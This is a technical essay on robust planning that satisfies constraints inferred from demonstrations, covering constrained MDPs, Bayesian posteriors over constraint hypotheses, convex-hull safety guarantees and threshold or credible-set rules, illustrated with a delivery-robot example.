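# Planning to satisfy every constraint in a credible set of inferred constraints

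## Inferred constraints and the requirement to satisfy all of them

Constraint inference means working out what a person treats as off limits from their behaviour. A learning system estimates the rules from demonstrations of a task, or from someone's judgements of how well various attempts went. Engineers use it when the rules are hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway, where the right distance to the next vehicle depends on speed, traffic and weather.

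Several candidate constraints usually fit the evidence, some better than others, and the system has to act without knowing which is true. A natural response is to look for a policy that would be acceptable under any of them. The difficulty is deciding how many of the weaker candidates to include, because each one added can rule out useful actions.

Liu and colleagues use an example with two paths to a goal to show why a system might learn constraints instead of learning a penalty and subtracting it from the reward. Suppose the shorter path earns 10, the longer one earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer one. A rule against the shorter path explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for using it. If the longer path's reward then drops to 8, a system that learned the rule still takes the longer path, but one that learned the penalty switches to the shorter path, since 10 minus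 1.5 is more than 8.

### Constrained decision problems and occupancy measures

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states s, actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution μ over starting states, and a reward r(s, a). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t).

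A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions c(s, a), each with a budget b. The policy must maximise reward while keeping the expected value of Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) at or below b. Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, used an undiscounted version to send a swarm of robots to a set of targets. They maximised the probability of a successful deployment, with time as the cost and the deadline as the budget.

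The mathematics gets much easier after a change of variables. For a given policy, let d(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which it visits state s and takes action a there:

d(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

This table of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected discounted reward is the expectation of Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t). If we write each time step as a sum over state-action pairs weighted by their probabilities, and then swap the order of the two sums, the factor that multiplies r(s, a) is d(s, a). So expected discounted reward is the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a) over all pairs, or r·d for short. The same steps give c·d for expected cost, so both are linear in d.

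Neither is linear in the policy itself, because the chance of reaching a state three moves away involves a product of three of the policy's action probabilities. The occupancy measure already includes those products.

Not every table d comes from a policy. The entries must be non-negative, and for each state s′ they must satisfy

Σ_a d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_s Σ_a P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

In words, discounted visits to s′ equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from all states. If P is known, these conditions are linear too. A constrained MDP can therefore be written as a linear program, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) do in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They recover the policy from the solution by dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024)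 instead multiplies d by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1, and a budget on discounted cost must then be multiplied by the same factor.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but Chow and colleagues point out that a constrained MDP may not. For example, if a shortcut has a constraint cost of 1 per use and the budget is 0.4, the best plan may be to take it 40% of the time.

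Some constraints prohibit states or actions outright, such as taking a shortcut through someone's living room, while others allow costs up to a budget. The same notation covers both. A prohibition assigns a cost of 1 to every forbidden state-action pair and 0 to all others, with a budget of zero, so the policy must give the forbidden pairs zero probability. With a positive budget, the policy may enter even a very costly state if it does so rarely enough, as Liu and colleagues note.

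When outcomes are random, a zero budget can be impossible to meet because any action might lead to a forbidden state. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) instead uses chance constraints, which permit an action as long as the probability of reaching a forbidden state stays below a chosen level.

### What demonstrations cannot settle

Demonstrations carry information about constraints through the rewards that demonstrators pass up. If a demonstrator goes around a region when cutting through it would have earned more reward, a constraint probably rules out the direct route. The detour alone doesn't show which states are forbidden, because the direct route may cross twenty states and a ban on any one of them would explain the detour.

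Some constraints hardly affect the demonstrated path, so the demonstration provides almost no evidence for or against them. Liu and colleagues draw a small map with a start, a goal, a demonstrated path and three different constraints that all fit the path. A barrier in the central row explains why the demonstrator took extra steps, but forbidden regions in the top and bottom rows hardly affect the path. A system could even mark every unvisited state as forbidden without contradicting any demonstration.

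In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, an algorithm inferred constraints from 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world. It added them one at a time, choosing each for how much it improved the fit. The improvement dropped off after the fourth constraint. The fifth was still correct, but the sixth was a spot on the edge of the area the demonstrator had visited, which the algorithm picked by mistake while true constraints remained outside that area.

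A common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the data. This tie-breaking convention treats regions that nobody had reason to visit as allowed, which is a risky default for a system that is about to do something new.

Avoidance is also ambiguous because a person may avoid a place out of dislike rather than because of a constraint. Most methods remove this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known and only the constraint is unknown.

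### A posterior over constraint hypotheses

Instead of choosing one candidate, a system can keep them all and attach a probability to each. Call each candidate a constraint hypothesis h; it is either a set of forbidden states or actions, or a cost function with a budget. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the system has taken the demonstrations D into account. By Bayes' rule,

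p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(D | h′) p(h′)

Here p(h) is the prior probability of h, before any demonstrations. The likelihood p(D | h) is the probability that a demonstrator who obeyed h would have produced D.

The likelihood needs a model of the demonstrator. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume someone noisily rational, who favours high-reward trajectories without always choosing the best. In a world without chance, the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

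p(ξ | h) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(h) if ξ respects h, and 0 otherwise

The parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator pursues reward. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimisation. Z(h) is the sum of exp(β R) over every trajectory that h permits, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of N independent demonstrations is the product of their individual probabilities.

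Now put this into Bayes' rule. Take two hypotheses that the demonstrations never break. The exp(β R) terms for the observed trajectories are identical under both, because the trajectories and their rewards are the same, so these terms cancel. What is left is

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) / Z(h)^N

and any hypothesis that a demonstration breaks drops to zero. The survivors gain according to how much they shrink Z, which shrinks most when h rules out routes that a reward-seeker would probably have taken. A ban on an attractive route that nobody used therefore gains probability quickly. A ban on an unattractive one gains very little, and if stronger rivals are in play it may even lose ground.

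Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, B, C or D, with rewards of 10, 8, 5 and 1 respectively. Its designers consider four hypotheses. Under h1 no route is forbidden, under h2 only A is, under h3 only B, and under h4 only C. (Combinations such as a ban on both A and B are left out to keep the example small.) The hypotheses have priors of 0.62, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05 respectively, β is 0.2, and the robot has watched a person make the trip once, by route D.

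With every route open, such a person would choose D about 7.5% of the time. The figure rises to 13.7% if A is closed, 10.8% if B is closed and 9.0% if C is closed. Multiplying each probability by its prior and rescaling so that the results add to 1 gives a posterior, to two decimals, of 0.50 for h1, 0.30 for h2, 0.15 for h3 and 0.05 for h4. No hypothesis forbids D, because the one demonstration used it.

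More data of the same kind would sharpen these probabilities but not settle which hypothesis is true. If D made five trips instead of one, h2 would have a probability of about 0.73 and h1 0.11, with h3 still at 0.14 and h4 at 0.02. All four hypotheses would remain in the consistent set, which contains every hypothesis that the data do not rule out, whatever its probability.

Scobee and Sastry used their likelihood only to find the best-fitting constraint. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) inferred a full posterior in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, and listed robust policy optimisation among the things it would make possible. Their method also handles stochastic environments, where the likelihood is the product of the action and transition probabilities along a trajectory. The transition probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, so they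 cancel, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains for inference about rewards.

The evidence can also be feedback. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have people sort demonstrations into groups from best to worst. Their likelihood uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one demonstration to another rises with how much higher its reward is. Breaking a constraint lowers the reward. When constraints vary over a continuous space, the hypotheses can't be listed one by one, so *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and draws several sample constraints from it.

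A different model of the demonstrator gives a different posterior from the same data. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) treats the demonstrations as equally likely under every constraint that would make them locally optimal, and as impossible under all others. The Bayesian update then only eliminates some constraints and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so a constraint gets no extra probability for forbidding a tempting route.

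Even the consistent set depends on this choice. If the robot assumed that the demonstrator always took the best permitted route, it would rule out all four of its hypotheses, because D is not the best permitted route under any of them.

### One policy for every hypothesis

Let C be the set of hypotheses that the designer decides to guard against. The central problem is to find the occupancy measure that solves

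maximise r·d subject to c_h·d ≤ b_h for every h in C

where d must also satisfy the flow conditions given earlier. At most one of the robot's hypotheses is true, yet the policy has to satisfy all the members of C at once. With known dynamics and a finite C, each hypothesis contributes one more linear inequality and the problem remains a linear program. Each inequality can remove policies and never restores any, so the best achievable reward cannot rise as C grows. If the hypotheses are prohibitions, the policy must avoid everything that any of them forbids.

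For the robot, d is just the probability of taking each route, four numbers that add up to 1.

| Route | Reward | Forbidden under | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | h2 | 0.30 |
| B | 8 | h3 | 0.15 |
| C | 5 | h4 | 0.05 |
| D | 1 | none | 0 |

The last column gives the violation probability, which is the posterior probability that a policy breaks the true constraint. Suppose the set covers all four hypotheses. Then h2 forces the probability of A to zero, h3 does the same to B and h4 to C, while h1 adds nothing. Only D is left, with a reward of 1. Mixing routes does not help, because a prohibition has no budget to spend. (If each ban were instead a budget of 0.1 expected uses, the robot could take A, B and C a tenth of the time each and D otherwise, for an expected reward of 3.)

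The robot gives up a lot to satisfy every constraint. It rules out route A, even though A is allowed with probability 0.70 and everything is allowed under the most probable single hypothesis. It also rules out route C, which is worth five times as much as D, because of a hypothesis with probability 0.05.

The robust constrained MDP is a similar-looking problem in which the constraints must hold for every model in an uncertainty set. In most of this literature, the models differ in their dynamics, as in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020), *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025). The idea of an uncertainty set is close to that of a consistent set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that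 are plausible given the data.

When only the constraint is uncertain, a policy has the same occupancy measure d under every hypothesis, and the objective and constraints are all linear in d. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) defines a problem in which the worst cases for the objective and for each constraint may come from different transition probabilities. A policy then has a different occupancy measure under each, so the objective and constraints are not all linear in a single d, and standard duality arguments can break down.

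The nearest precedent for the constraint-only case is the swarm problem of Chow and colleagues. They allowed the cost of each state-action pair to exceed its nominal value by up to a stated amount, capped the total of these excesses at a number Γ, and required the policy to meet its deadline for every combination within the cap. The problem remained a linear program, and they found a transformation that cut the number of constraints from possibly exponential to linear in the problem's size. Γ sets the degree of caution, from zero, where the designer trusts the nominal costs, to its maximum, where every cost can take its worst value at once. They had no posterior from which to choose Γ, and remarked that a probabilistic description of such errors is often hard to get.

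Researchers disagree about how a system should use the posterior it has after inferring its constraints. One position is to cover the entire consistent set, since any hypothesis in it could be true, even if that means taking route D. Another is to cover only a threshold set, the hypotheses whose individual posterior probability exceeds a stated value, and accept some chance of a violation. A related option is to cover a credible set, a group of hypotheses that together hold a stated share of the posterior, such as 95%. The remaining position, minimax regret, is to compare each policy with the best policy for each hypothesis and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

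These positions differ on how much of the system's caution comes from the choice of set and how much from the data. They also differ on whether the posterior is reliable enough to justify discarding any hypotheses, since the true constraint may not be among them. A rule for choosing policies is of little use if nobody can compute the policy it selects. That computation is straightforward for four routes and known dynamics, but it can become very hard when the dynamics are also uncertain.

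## The case for satisfying every constraint the data allow

If the true constraint is among the hypotheses and the demonstrations are sound, the data can't rule it out. The true constraint therefore belongs to the consistent set, and a policy that satisfies every constraint in the set satisfies the true one too. This argument doesn't use the posterior.

The consistent set does not depend on the exact prior probability of each constraint, which is an advantage because these priors are hard to justify. Few designers of a delivery robot would have records of how often customers ban route C. If one designer sets the prior of that ban at 0.05 and another at 0.5, they get different posteriors but the same consistent set, and both robots take route D. A designer who discards improbable hypotheses needs roughly accurate priors.

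A small violation probability is also easy to misread. For a robot that takes route C, the probability is 0.05. Because the true constraint is the same on every trip, this means there is a 5% chance that every trip breaks it, not that one trip in twenty does.

The guarantee also lasts, because new demonstrations, if they are sound, can only remove hypotheses from the consistent set. A policy that satisfied every hypothesis in the set will still satisfy those that remain. Probabilities, however, can rise as well as fall. After five trips by route D, the ban on route A became the most probable hypothesis, so a designer who had ignored it at first would have had to change the robot's policy.

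### Finding the consistent set from optimality conditions

A robot arm that has to avoid an obstacle of unknown size has infinitely many constraint hypotheses, so it can't check them one at a time. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) handles this case by assuming that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the trajectory would lower its cost without breaking a constraint. The method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that a locally optimal trajectory has to satisfy.

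The conditions give each constraint a multiplier λ, which measures how much the constraint keeps the demonstrator from lowering the cost. The demonstration must obey the constraint. The multiplier can't be negative, and it must be zero unless the demonstration touches the constraint's boundary. The gradient of the cost and the gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, must sum to zero.

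Suppose someone pushing a trolley along a corridor wants to reach position 10, so the cost of stopping at x is (x − 10)². The trolley may not go past an unknown limit θ, and the person stops at 6. The slope of the cost there is 2(6 − 10) = −8, so λ must be 8 to cancel it. Since λ isn't zero, the trolley must be at the limit, so θ is 6.

Now suppose the person only wanted to reach position 4 and stopped there. The slope of the cost is zero, so λ is zero and θ could be any number from 4 upwards. The consistent set contains all of those values, and they all allow a position only if it is at most 4.

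In a real problem, θ might list the edges of several box-shaped obstacles, and a trajectory has many time steps. Chou and colleagues search for values of θ and the multipliers that meet the KKT conditions for all the demonstrations at once. When the forbidden region is a union of boxes, this search becomes a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers).

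Write g(p, θ) ≤ 0 when the constraint with parameters θ allows state p. The guaranteed-safe states are those that every consistent constraint allows:

G = ⋂ {p : g(p, θ) ≤ 0}, taken over every θ in the consistent set

A state is guaranteed safe if no constraint consistent with the data forbids it, and guaranteed unsafe if every such constraint does. All other states remain undecided. To test whether a state is guaranteed safe, the solver looks for a consistent constraint that forbids it, so a single calculation can cover infinitely many hypotheses. Chou and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the states their method certifies as safe or unsafe really are.

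Weaker assumptions about the demonstrator leave more constraints in the consistent set. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) generated trajectories that cost less than the demonstrated one and treated them as unsafe, because the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen one of them. That inference requires a demonstrator who finds the lowest-cost permitted trajectory overall and a cost function that the robot knows exactly. The 2020 method needs only local optimality and tolerates some uncertainty about the cost, but it can prove less from the demonstrations. For example, if the person with the trolley might have been aiming for 6, stopping at 6 no longer shows that 7 is off limits.

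### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

A safety guarantee need not assume that the demonstrators optimised anything. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume only that every demonstration is safe and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features of the states and actions. The demonstrators may want different things, and the robot needn't know what. For instance, one driver may turn left at a junction and another right, while both keep their distance from other cars.

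Suppose a delivery company records two features of its three human couriers' shifts, the average number of lawn crossings x and road crossings y. The couriers' feature counts (x, y) are (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). All three couriers keep within limits that nobody has written down. The company wants to know which other combinations a robot could safely use.

Take (2,1). It is a weighted average of the three demonstrations, with a weight of 1/4 on (0,0), 1/2 on (4,0) and 1/4 on (0,4). Now consider any constraint of the form ax + by ≤ c that all three couriers satisfy. The robot's cost is

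2a + b = ¼(0) + ½(4a) + ¼(4b) ≤ ¼c + ½c + ¼c = c

because each bracket is one courier's cost, and none of those exceeds c. So (2,1) is safe under every consistent constraint, whatever a, b and c are. The same steps work for any weighted average of any number of safe demonstrations. Together these averages make up the convex hull of the demonstrations, which here is the triangle with the three couriers at its corners.

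The averages are of expected counts, not positions. If one courier passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging their positions gives a path that runs into the tree. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two paths never hits the tree, and its expected counts are the average of the two couriers' counts.

The guarantee doesn't extend outside the triangle. All three couriers satisfy the limit x + y ≤ 4, which a robot at (3,3) would break with a total of 6. But they also satisfy the separate limits x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 4, which allow (3,3). Knowing that the couriers were optimising wouldn't help determine which limits apply. Under either set, a courier who likes lawns and dislikes roads would choose (4,0), one with the opposite tastes would choose (0,4), and one who dislikes both would choose (0,0).

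The same thing happens at every point outside the hull. Some straight line separates the point from all the demonstrations, and that line is a constraint that the demonstrations satisfy and the point breaks. Lindner and colleagues prove this for any number of features. The hull is therefore the largest region that anyone can guarantee is safe given only safe demonstrations and linear costs.

It also makes planning manageable. Infinitely many constraints fit the couriers' data, but the triangle has only three sides: x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 4. The first two hold automatically because counts can't be negative, so enforcing x + y ≤ 4 is enough to satisfy every constraint in the consistent set. In general, the sides of the hull become the constraints of an ordinary constrained MDP. A hull with many features can have very many sides, so Lindner and colleagues add demonstrations one at a time,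 each time choosing the one furthest from the current hull, and stop when the rest are close to it. This leaves out a little of the guaranteed region but can't include anything unsafe.

A robot that satisfies every constraint consistent with the demonstrations can end up doing little more than imitating them. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, it is highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. The robot then does what the best demonstrator for its task already did, as the delivery robot did when it took route D. Learning the constraints is more useful when the environment changes, because the limits on feature counts still apply but a copied policy may produce different counts.

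### Experiments with the convex hull

Lindner and colleagues tested their method in 10 × 10 grid worlds with 20 goal cells and 10 cells where four constraints limited how often the agent could visit. They ran each method with 100 random seeds and 26 numbers of demonstrations in each of three settings, for 7,800 runs per method. The agent faced the same kind of task as the demonstrators in one setting and new goals in another. In the third, its moves were deterministic, whereas actions in training had a 20% chance of being random.

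The hull method consistently returned safe policies in all three settings, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. An idealised imitator that reused the best demonstrated policy matched the hull method exactly until the dynamics changed, when it became unsafe.

None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infer a reward that explains behaviour, learned safe policies. Even a version that was given the demonstrators' true rewards, and only had to learn a penalty for breaking constraints, failed to do so. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions, each of which the agent may take at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose each with probability one half. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must be equal for the two actions, so always taking the first action earns just as much but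 breaks the limit on that action.

They also simulated a car at a four-way intersection. The car counted as safe if it exceeded the speed limit in no more than 20% of time steps, drove too close to other cars in no more than 20%, collided in no more than 5% and left the road in no more than 10%. These limits are loose for a car, but the guarantee is only that the robot stays within the demonstrators' limits, however loose. They used five seeds and 30 different numbers of demonstrations per setting. Every policy the optimiser found inside the hull was safe, and returns were high once there were about 200 demonstrations. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or following distances.

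In one setting the demonstrators only ever turned left or right, but a car using the hull method still went straight safely. It could generalise because the researchers had assumed that the direction of travel didn't matter for safety. They built the hull from only four features, one for each kind of bad event, although their full list also recorded which way the car went. If they had included the feature for going straight, every demonstration would have scored zero on it, and any policy that went straight would have fallen outside the hull. Their assumption about the constraints is very reasonable for a car at a junction, but it didn't come from the demonstrations, so the result doesn't refute the claim that full coverage is close to imitation.

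### When the guaranteed-safe region is too small

The main objection to satisfying every constraint consistent with the demonstrations is that it may leave the robot unable to do anything useful. Chou, Ozay and Berenson make this objection to their own earlier approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. The guaranteed-safe region can be tiny, or it can be split into disconnected parts, with the start in one and the goal in another. They give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where no trajectory through the clutter is guaranteed to be safe unless the demonstrations press against each of the many obstacles.

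In one test of the problem, a simulated quadrotor had to carry a load of uncertain weight around an obstacle of uncertain size. A single demonstration had to provide information about seven unknown numbers, six for the obstacle and one for the limit on squared control effort. It showed that effort up to 97.85 was safe, but it hadn't reached the limit, so the safety of anything between 97.85 and 100 remained unknown, as with the trolley that stopped at 4. No trajectory could reach the goal within the 30 time steps allowed while satisfying every constraint consistent with the demonstration.

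Since full coverage was impossible, the researchers compared three planners that cover less:

- Their own planner looked for a trajectory that satisfied as much of the consistent set as possible. The first plan satisfied 69.1% of it. After each violation the planner removed the constraints that the new information had ruled out and planned again.
- A scenario planner drew constraints at random from the consistent set and enforced all of them. It kept drawing until no trajectory could satisfy them all, then used the last trajectory that had worked.
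- An optimistic planner avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe states, with a small margin, and replanned when it hit something.

The researchers' planner averaged 0.54 violations, the scenario planner 1.30 and the optimistic planner 9.10. The scenario planner comes closest of the three to full coverage, but it did worse than the researchers' planner because the order of the random draws determined which constraints it left out. If a robot can't satisfy every constraint, it seems better to choose carefully which ones to give up than to leave that to chance. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' planner, because the true constraints in the test came from the same uniform distribution that the planner assumed. The result also isn't evidence against full coverage in tasks where it is possible.

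A second experiment included such a task, in which a quadrotor had to cross a maze after five demonstrations had revealed five obstacles but little about their size. The guaranteed-safe planner from the earlier 2020 paper found a route, but its control cost of 6.29 was nearly five times the average of 1.28 for the newer planner, which could plan through undecided space. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51, even though it often explored a dead end.

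The newer planner achieved this without accepting collisions. The quadrotor could sense obstacles within two metres, and the researchers required that it always be able to see an undecided area and brake before entering it. If the passage turned out to be blocked, it switched to a backup plan. This is a strong argument against full coverage for physical obstacles, since the robot can detect them in time to stop. The argument is weaker for constraints that may have no visible sign, such as a customer's rule against crossing the lawn. The robot may learn of that rule only by breaking it.

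The same paper reports an experiment in which a seven-jointed arm reached around a shelf, without a guaranteed-safe planner for comparison. After two demonstrations, the arm reached its goal with 8.19 radians of joint movement. It needed 18.24 without the demonstrations or the assumption that obstacles are unions of boxes, and an optimistic planner needed 143.31. On the way, the arm bumped into a box that was missing from its model. No single-box constraint was consistent with both the collision and the demonstrations, so the set of consistent constraints was empty until the software allowed for two boxes. Even a plan that satisfied every one-box constraint would not have been guaranteed to avoid the second box.

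Sampling error can shrink the region further. The convex-hull argument uses each demonstrator's expected feature counts, but the robot has to estimate these from a limited number of trajectories. Lindner and colleagues consider keeping only the points that lie in the hull for every plausible set of estimates. This restores the exact guarantee with high probability, but if the estimates are too uncertain, no points remain.

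In the driving experiments, the optimiser sometimes failed to find a policy inside the hull when the hull was small. The car then stood still before the intersection, which was safe and earned a return of zero. Stopping there is an acceptable fallback for a car, but a quadrotor already in the air with a heavy load may not have one.

### More varied demonstrations

Defenders of full coverage can reply that a small region is a sign of poor data and better data will enlarge it. In the example, suppose a fourth courier averages four lawn crossings and four road crossings per shift. That rules out the constraint x + y ≤ 4, so the guaranteed region grows from the triangle to the whole square, which includes (3,3). The data need to come from demonstrators who want different things and so run up against different limits, since a hundred more shifts at (4,0) would not have enlarged the region.

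Lindner and colleagues prove that this works in the long run. Assume that each demonstrator is optimal for a reward drawn at random, that the robot's reward comes from the same distribution, and that all rewards are weighted sums of the features. Let V be the number of corners of the true safe region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hull contains a policy as good as the best safe one once the number of demonstrations reaches

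k = log(δ/V) / log(1 − δ/V)

For a square, V is 4, and 349 demonstrations are enough for a 95% probability. A four-dimensional box has 16 corners, and the formula gives 1,843 demonstrations. With ten features, the box has 1,024 corners, and the formula gives about 203,000. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the simulated car drove well after about 200 demonstrations with four features. Still, the number of corners can grow very quickly as the designer adds features, and higher-dimensional features did require more demonstrations in the researchers' simplest, single-state test problems. The researchers also prove a similar result for demonstrators who are only noisily rational.

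The reply is therefore strongest when a few features capture everything that could matter and demonstrations are easy to provide. It's weaker for the arm in the cluttered home, where someone would have to demonstrate a movement close to every obstacle.

Collecting more demonstrations also makes the assumption that they are all safe less likely to hold. Lindner and colleagues name this assumption as a main limitation of their method. Suppose the true limits are x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 4, and a careless courier averages ten lawn crossings. If the company adds that courier to the original three, the hull stretches to (10,0) and now contains (5,2), which violates x ≤ 4. With full coverage, the designer no longer has to trust the prior but must trust every demonstration. If each of 200 demonstrators independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 13%.

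## The case for covering only constraints above a posterior threshold

A company that doesn't want to trust all 200 couriers can use a likelihood that allows for mistakes. For example, it might assume that each courier independently has a 1% chance of breaking the true constraint. One careless courier then makes the true constraint less probable without ruling it out, but the data can't rule out any other constraint either. Even a limit that all 200 couriers broke keeps a positive probability, because 200 independent mistakes have a probability of 10^−400. The consistent set therefore contains every hypothesis the company started with, and a robot that satisfies all of them is as restricted as it would have been without the couriers' data.

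Rankings scored with the Bradley-Terry model have the same effect, because the model gives every possible ranking some probability. Noisy evidence can make a hypothesis very improbable but never impossible, so a designer who relies on it has to choose a probability below which to ignore a hypothesis.

Full coverage also implies an extreme view of how bad a violation is. The delivery robot earns 4 fewer units of reward by taking route D instead of route C. If breaking the ban on C would lose L units, the expected loss from taking C is 0.05L, so avoiding C is worthwhile only if L is more than 80. For a ban with a probability of one in a million, L would have to exceed 4 million. A designer can always think of another improbable ban, and at some point guarding against it gives up more reward than it could plausibly save.

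The same calculation is a reason not to use one threshold for every constraint. A 1% chance that a customer dislikes wheel marks on the grass matters much less than a 1% chance that robots are forbidden to cross a school playground. A designer can set a lower threshold for the constraints that protect people, but has to know which ones those are.

### A bound on the violation probability

Ignoring improbable hypotheses still leaves a guarantee. Suppose the set C holds posterior mass 1 − δ and the policy π satisfies every hypothesis in it. Any hypothesis that π breaks must then lie outside C, and the hypotheses outside C have a total probability of δ:

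Σ_{h broken by π} p(h | D) ≤ Σ_{h not in C} p(h | D) = δ

The left-hand side is the violation probability, so it is at most δ. The same argument holds for a continuous range of hypotheses, with integrals in place of the sums.

The bound can be loose. If C contains only h1 and h2, δ is 0.20, but a robot that takes route B violates a constraint with probability 0.15. The other 0.05 is the probability of the ban on route C, which the robot doesn't use.

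A designer can also limit the violation probability directly, without first choosing a set of constraints. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* formulates an ideal version of this problem, in which the planner minimizes its objective over trajectories that are safe with probability at least 1 − ε under the posterior. The planner can choose which constraints to satisfy, as long as their total probability is at least 1 − ε. This freedom is useful because sets with equal probability can require very different amounts of caution. With either approach, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the posterior.

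### Three rules for choosing the set

A designer who does choose a set first can use one of three rules:

- An absolute threshold on each hypothesis's probability gives a threshold set.
- A mass rule builds a credible set by adding hypotheses in order of probability, from the top, until their total reaches 1 − δ.
- A relative threshold keeps every hypothesis that is at least some stated fraction as probable as the leading one.

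Statisticians who average the predictions of many models call the relative threshold Occam's window. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) applies it at every time step to decide which models to keep.

For the delivery robot, absolute thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 give three different routes.

| Threshold | Hypotheses covered | Posterior mass | Best route | Reward | Violation probability |
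|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | h1, h2 | 0.80 | B | 8 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | h1, h2, h3 | 0.95 | C | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | all four | 1.00 | D | 1 | 0 |

A mass rule with targets of 75%, 95% and 99% gives the same three sets, and so do relative thresholds of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/50.

The rules can lead to different routes when the posterior changes. After five trips by route D, the probabilities are 0.73 for h2, 0.14 for h3 and 0.11 for h1. The absolute threshold of 0.1 and the 95% mass rule still cover all three, so the robot still takes C. But a relative threshold of one fifth is now about 0.146, and h3 falls just below it. The robot switches to route B even though the ban on B is almost as probable as before, because the ban on A has become much more probable and raised the threshold.

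Only the mass rule lets the designer choose δ. With an absolute threshold, the discarded mass can be as large as the threshold times the number of discarded hypotheses. For example, if there are 1,000 hypotheses with a probability of 0.001 each, a threshold of 0.01 discards them all, and the robot's plan doesn't have to satisfy any of the inferred constraints.

A relative threshold always keeps the leading hypothesis, but it can discard almost everything else. If the leading hypothesis has a probability of 0.01 and 9,900 others have 0.0001 each, a threshold of one twentieth of the leading probability discards 99% of the posterior. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) describes how many poorly fitting models can together keep a large share of the probability, and treats this as a reason to remove them. That makes sense when the goal is a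 clear explanation of the data, but it's a bad reason to remove constraints, since the true one may be among those discarded.

The version of Occam's window in that paper also drops any model that has a simpler and more probable version. For the delivery robot, "no route is forbidden" is a simpler version of each single ban and has the highest probability, 0.50. This step would drop every ban and send the robot down route A, where it would violate a constraint with probability 0.30.

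### Dividing one hypothesis into several

Which constraints an absolute threshold covers also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose a second designer splits h3 into two hypotheses, one that route B is off limits because the road is private and one that it is off limits because residents object to the noise. Each has a probability of 0.075. Both forbid B, so the violation probability of B is still 0.15. But neither reaches the threshold of 0.1, so the robot covers only h1 and h2 and takes B instead of C.

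A relative threshold of one fifth has the same problem, because the cut-off is again 0.1. Splitting the leading hypothesis has the opposite effect, because it lowers the cut-off for all the others.

The mass rule does better. With a target of 95%, it adds both halves of h3 and the robot still takes C. But the rule's choice can change if the pieces are small enough to move down the ranking. With a target of 82%, the rule covers h1, h2 and h3. If the designer divides h3 into four pieces of 0.0375, h4, the ban on route C, ranks above all of them, and h1, h2 and h4 are enough to reach the target. The robot switches from C to B, and its violation probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The bound still holds, because 0.15 is less than the permitted 0.18.

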